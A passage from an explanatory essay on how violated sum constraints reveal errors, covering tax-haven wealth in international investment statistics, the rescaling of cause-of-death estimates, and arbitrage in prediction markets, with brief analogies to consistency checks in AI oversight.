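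They divide this into −$10.2 trillion for advanced economies and +$2.7 trillion for emerging and developing ones. The split doesn't show which group's figures are wrong, because only the sum has a known value and one group can really owe the other money.

The gap has widened, possibly without more assets going missing. Assets and liabilities have both grown mainly because prices and exchange rates changed. If statisticians miss the same shares every year and those shares double in price, the resulting gap doubles too.

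Zucman (2013), in *The Missing Wealth of Nations*, traced much of an earlier gap to households with money in tax havens. Such a gap can arise, for example, if a resident of France buys American shares through a Swiss bank and doesn't declare them.

- American statisticians record a liability, because someone abroad owns the shares.
- Swiss statisticians rightly record nothing, because the owner isn't Swiss.
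- French statisticians should record an asset but don't know that it exists.

The world's recorded liabilities then exceed its recorded assets by the value of the shares. The United States also records the dividends on the shares as a payment, but France doesn't record them as a receipt. Recorded payments therefore exceed recorded receipts, as they do in the primary income discrepancy.

The excess of liabilities couldn't establish this explanation by itself, because statisticians might have counted some liabilities twice or missed assets that companies or governments owned. Zucman combined it with more detailed evidence from anomalies in individual countries' investment positions and from a Swiss dataset that other researchers hadn't used. He estimated that households kept about 8% of their financial wealth in tax havens and that three-quarters of this went unrecorded. He had written in an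 earlier seminar abstract that most of the money was in mutual funds.

According to Zucman's 2012 draft, official statistics showed the eurozone as the world's second-largest net debtor, but including the missing assets made it a net creditor. That result required assumptions about who owned those assets, because a world total doesn't show how ownership is divided.

Later data supported the general scale of the estimate. In *Who Owns the Wealth in Tax Havens?*, Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017) used newly published statistics to estimate that offshore wealth equaled 10% of world GDP. They also estimated how much belonged to each country's residents. Residents of the Gulf states and some Latin American countries held the equivalent of 60% of GDP offshore, compared with about 15% for continental Europeans and a few percent for Scandinavians. This is only partial confirmation because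 Zucman worked on both studies, but the second used data that weren't available for the first.

Tax evasion left a residual because the evaders hid only one side of each holding, while the countries where the shares were issued still recorded the other. People who control more of the records can hide discrepancies more effectively. Research on power grids has shown that coordinated false meter readings can satisfy every balance equation, and that the remedy is to secure some measurements independently so that an attacker can't alter them.

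### Causes of death scaled to a separate total

Each death has one underlying cause in official statistics, so the deaths from all causes must add up to the total number of deaths. When specialists estimate deaths separately for each disease, their figures can easily add up to more than that total. A malnourished child may catch measles and die of pneumonia, and experts on each condition could reasonably count that death as theirs. A programme that raises money to fight one disease may also have a reason to prefer a high figure. Both can produce the same excess, so the excess alone can't show whether experts counted the same deaths or favoured high figures.

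The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project led by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, estimates total deaths separately from deaths by cause. The total comes from death registers, censuses and surveys, which can often show how many people died even where few deaths have a medically certified cause. Researchers model each cause on its own. Then, for each country, year, age group and sex, they multiply all the cause estimates by the same factor so that they add up to the total.

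In this invented example, there were 1,000 deaths but the separate estimates add up to 1,200, so the factor is 1,000/1,200, or about 0.83.

| Cause | Correct | Separate estimate | Scaled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 300 | 300 | 250 |
| Diarrhoea | 200 | 260 | 217 |
| Malaria | 150 | 240 | 200 |
| Everything else | 350 | 400 | 333 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

After scaling, the pneumonia estimate, which was exactly right, is 17% too low, and the malaria estimate, which was the worst, is still a third too high. If a health ministry divided its budget by the scaled figures, pneumonia would get too little money because of errors in the other estimates.

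Scaling reduces the total squared error in this example from 14,200 to about 5,600, but it doesn't always reduce it. The least-squares guarantee covers repairs that change every figure by the same amount, whereas scaling subtracts the most deaths from the largest figure. Suppose specialists correctly estimate 900 deaths from one cause, but estimate 200 from another that killed 100 people. Scaling the two estimates to the correct total of 1,000 gives 818 and 182, which raises the total squared error from 10,000 to about 13,400. Subtracting 50 from each would have reduced it to 5,000.

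The total is also an estimate. If it is 10% too low, scaling the causes to match it makes them 10% too low overall, even if the original figures were right. The researchers allow for uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the plausible range of each estimate. This widens the published ranges but doesn't remove an error that affects all the draws in the same direction.

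To find out which estimates are faulty, researchers need the unscaled figures and better evidence about individual deaths, such as post-mortem examinations or interviews with relatives about the symptoms.

### Prediction markets, where breaches are worth money

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events and can profit directly from inconsistent prices. On the platform Polymarket, a YES contract pays $1 if an event happens and a NO contract pays $1 if it doesn't. If one YES contract on each candidate in an election costs 97 cents in total, a trader can buy the set and make 3 cents whoever wins.

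Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, looked for breaches of this kind in sampled hours between 14 April and 19 May 2026. They counted a breach only if trading at prices on offer at the same moment would have made a profit after fees. They found 2,098 episodes in which YES contracts were too cheap compared with NO contracts, and 36 of the reverse.

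The likely reason is that Polymarket lets traders cash in one kind of breach early. With three candidates, NO contracts on A and B together pay exactly as much as $1 plus a YES contract on C:

| Winner | NO on A and NO on B | $1 and YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1 | $1 |
| B | $1 | $1 |
| C | $2 | $2 |

Polymarket will exchange the first pair for the second at any time, so a trader who finds cheap NO contracts gets some money back at once. It doesn't offer the reverse exchange, so a trader who buys a full set of cheap YES contracts usually can't use that money for anything else until the result is known.

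The two kinds of breach were about equally common on Polymarket's older trading system, which had no exchange in either direction. Gebele and colleagues warn that the old and new systems also differ in other ways. The comparison within the recent sample is stronger because both kinds of breach could occur in the same markets at the same time.

Some breaches closed within seconds, while others stayed open much longer. The duration analysis covers 624 episodes, fewer than the total counted. Of these, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Among the other 258, the median was 16 seconds when YES contracts were too cheap and 8 seconds when NO contracts were, although the second figure comes from only five episodes. The 16-second median is misleading on its own because it excludes the 366 longer episodes, more than half of those analyzed. However, sampling by the hour exaggerates the share of long episodes,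 because they are more likely to overlap any given hour.

### How large the gaps were

The size of a gap depends on which price we use. A buyer pays slightly more than the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, and these margins add up when someone buys a contract on every outcome. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, separated the margins from the midpoint prices in 16,036 Polymarket events with two to ten outcomes. The cost of a full set of YES contracts rose with the number of outcomes and was about 10 cents higher for ten outcomes than for two. The margins accounted for 96% of this increase.

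The midpoints are closer to what traders collectively believe. Averaged over the life of a market, they added up to $1 regardless of the number of outcomes. But when Zang and colleagues compared markets at the same stage, the sum rose with the number of outcomes and was roughly 3 to 13 cents higher with ten outcomes than with two. This increase was largest seven to 30 days before the result and smallest on the last day. They attribute it to the money that a correcting trade ties up. Trading costs may also matter, because nobody gains by correcting a gap smaller than those costs.

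Gaps between platforms can be larger and last longer. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used a language model to match equivalent and logically related contracts on ten platforms, and people checked the matches. Even the most actively traded sets were typically 2% to 4% away from consistent prices after trading costs. For many equivalent pairs, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit for nearly as long as both contracts were open.

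The 2024 US presidential election was the most heavily traded of these events. Before the result, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US platform, differed by about 3 cents on average after trading costs and by as much as 7 cents for sustained periods. Traders on both platforms could follow the same news, but they couldn't cancel a contract on one against a contract on the other, so they had to hold both until they settled.

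The two contracts also depended on slightly different events. Polymarket's depended on which candidate the main news networks declared the winner, and Kalshi's on who was inaugurated. Gebele and Matthes treat inauguration as implying that the networks had declared that candidate the winner, but concede that exceptions are conceivable. Another pair of contracts covered the highest temperature in New York, but one platform used the Central Park weather station and the other used LaGuardia Airport, so different prices could both have been right. The language model and the human checker both missed this difference. An auditor who compares two subquestions has to check that the constraint between them holds.

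### Breaches that come from the measurement

Comparing prices from different moments can also create a false residual. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025) estimated that traders made about $40 million from inconsistent Polymarket prices in the year to April 2025. Gebele and colleagues found $291,424 for the same period, less than a hundredth as much.

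Most of the difference comes from what each team counted. Saguillo and colleagues looked for opportunities using average prices, and carried the last price forward for up to two and a half hours if nobody traded. If news arrives in that time, an old price for one candidate and a new price for another may not sum to the required total, even though no trader could have bought at both prices. They also used a wider definition of the trades that exploited a breach. Gebele and colleagues counted trades only if a trader bought a complete set within ten minutes, or bought contracts and exchanged them within about ten seconds. Their figure probably leaves out some real profits, but each profit it includes is clearly linked to a breached constraint. The problem of combining old and new prices would also arise in decomposed oversight if models answered some subquestions before new evidence came in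 and others after it.

An auditor learns very little from checking a constraint that the system enforces automatically. Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, checked whether YES and NO contracts on the same basketball question added up to $1. They found seven exploitable breaches in 3,042 markets, lasting a median of 3.6 seconds. Polymarket treats an offer to buy YES at 60 cents as an offer to sell NO at 40 cents, so the two prices match by design. Gebele and colleagues compared the two sets of offers over a week and more than 300 million messages and found 20 mismatches, all of which looked like faults in the data feed.

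Prices can be biased even when they are consistent with each other by design. Zang and colleagues studied 275 contracts on whether the price of Bitcoin would rise or fall in the next five minutes. In the middle price ranges, the less likely side cost about 4 cents more than it was worth on average, and the likelier side about 4 cents less. These errors cancel in the sum, so they can be detected only by comparing the prices with the outcomes. The data cover a single day, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

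### What it takes to reward a correction

A trader who buys a full set of contracts doesn't need to know which one has the wrong price. The purchase pushes up all the prices, including any that were right, much as a least-squares repair spreads a residual over every answer. Traders who know which price is wrong can make money by buying or selling that contract alone, but they need information beyond the sum of the prices.

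The rewards also depend heavily on when traders receive them. Across all their data, Gebele and colleagues attribute about $1.086 million of profit to trades that used Polymarket's early exchange and $32,283 to complete sets held until the result. Competition seems to have reduced the typical reward, with the median profit from an exchange falling from about $1 until July 2024 to about 8 cents by early 2026. Ten accounts made roughly three-quarters of the money.

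An AI oversight scheme would have to create such rewards, since nobody otherwise earns anything by noticing that two subanswers don't fit. It would have to reward people when they demonstrate an inconsistency, because the correct answers may never arrive, and stop them from creating inconsistencies to collect the reward. In December 2025, three Polymarket accounts made an apparent profit of $381,748 in seven minutes from 75 trades. Prices just before and after were normal. The researchers suspect that related accounts placed artificial orders to move money between themselves, and left these trades out of their totals.
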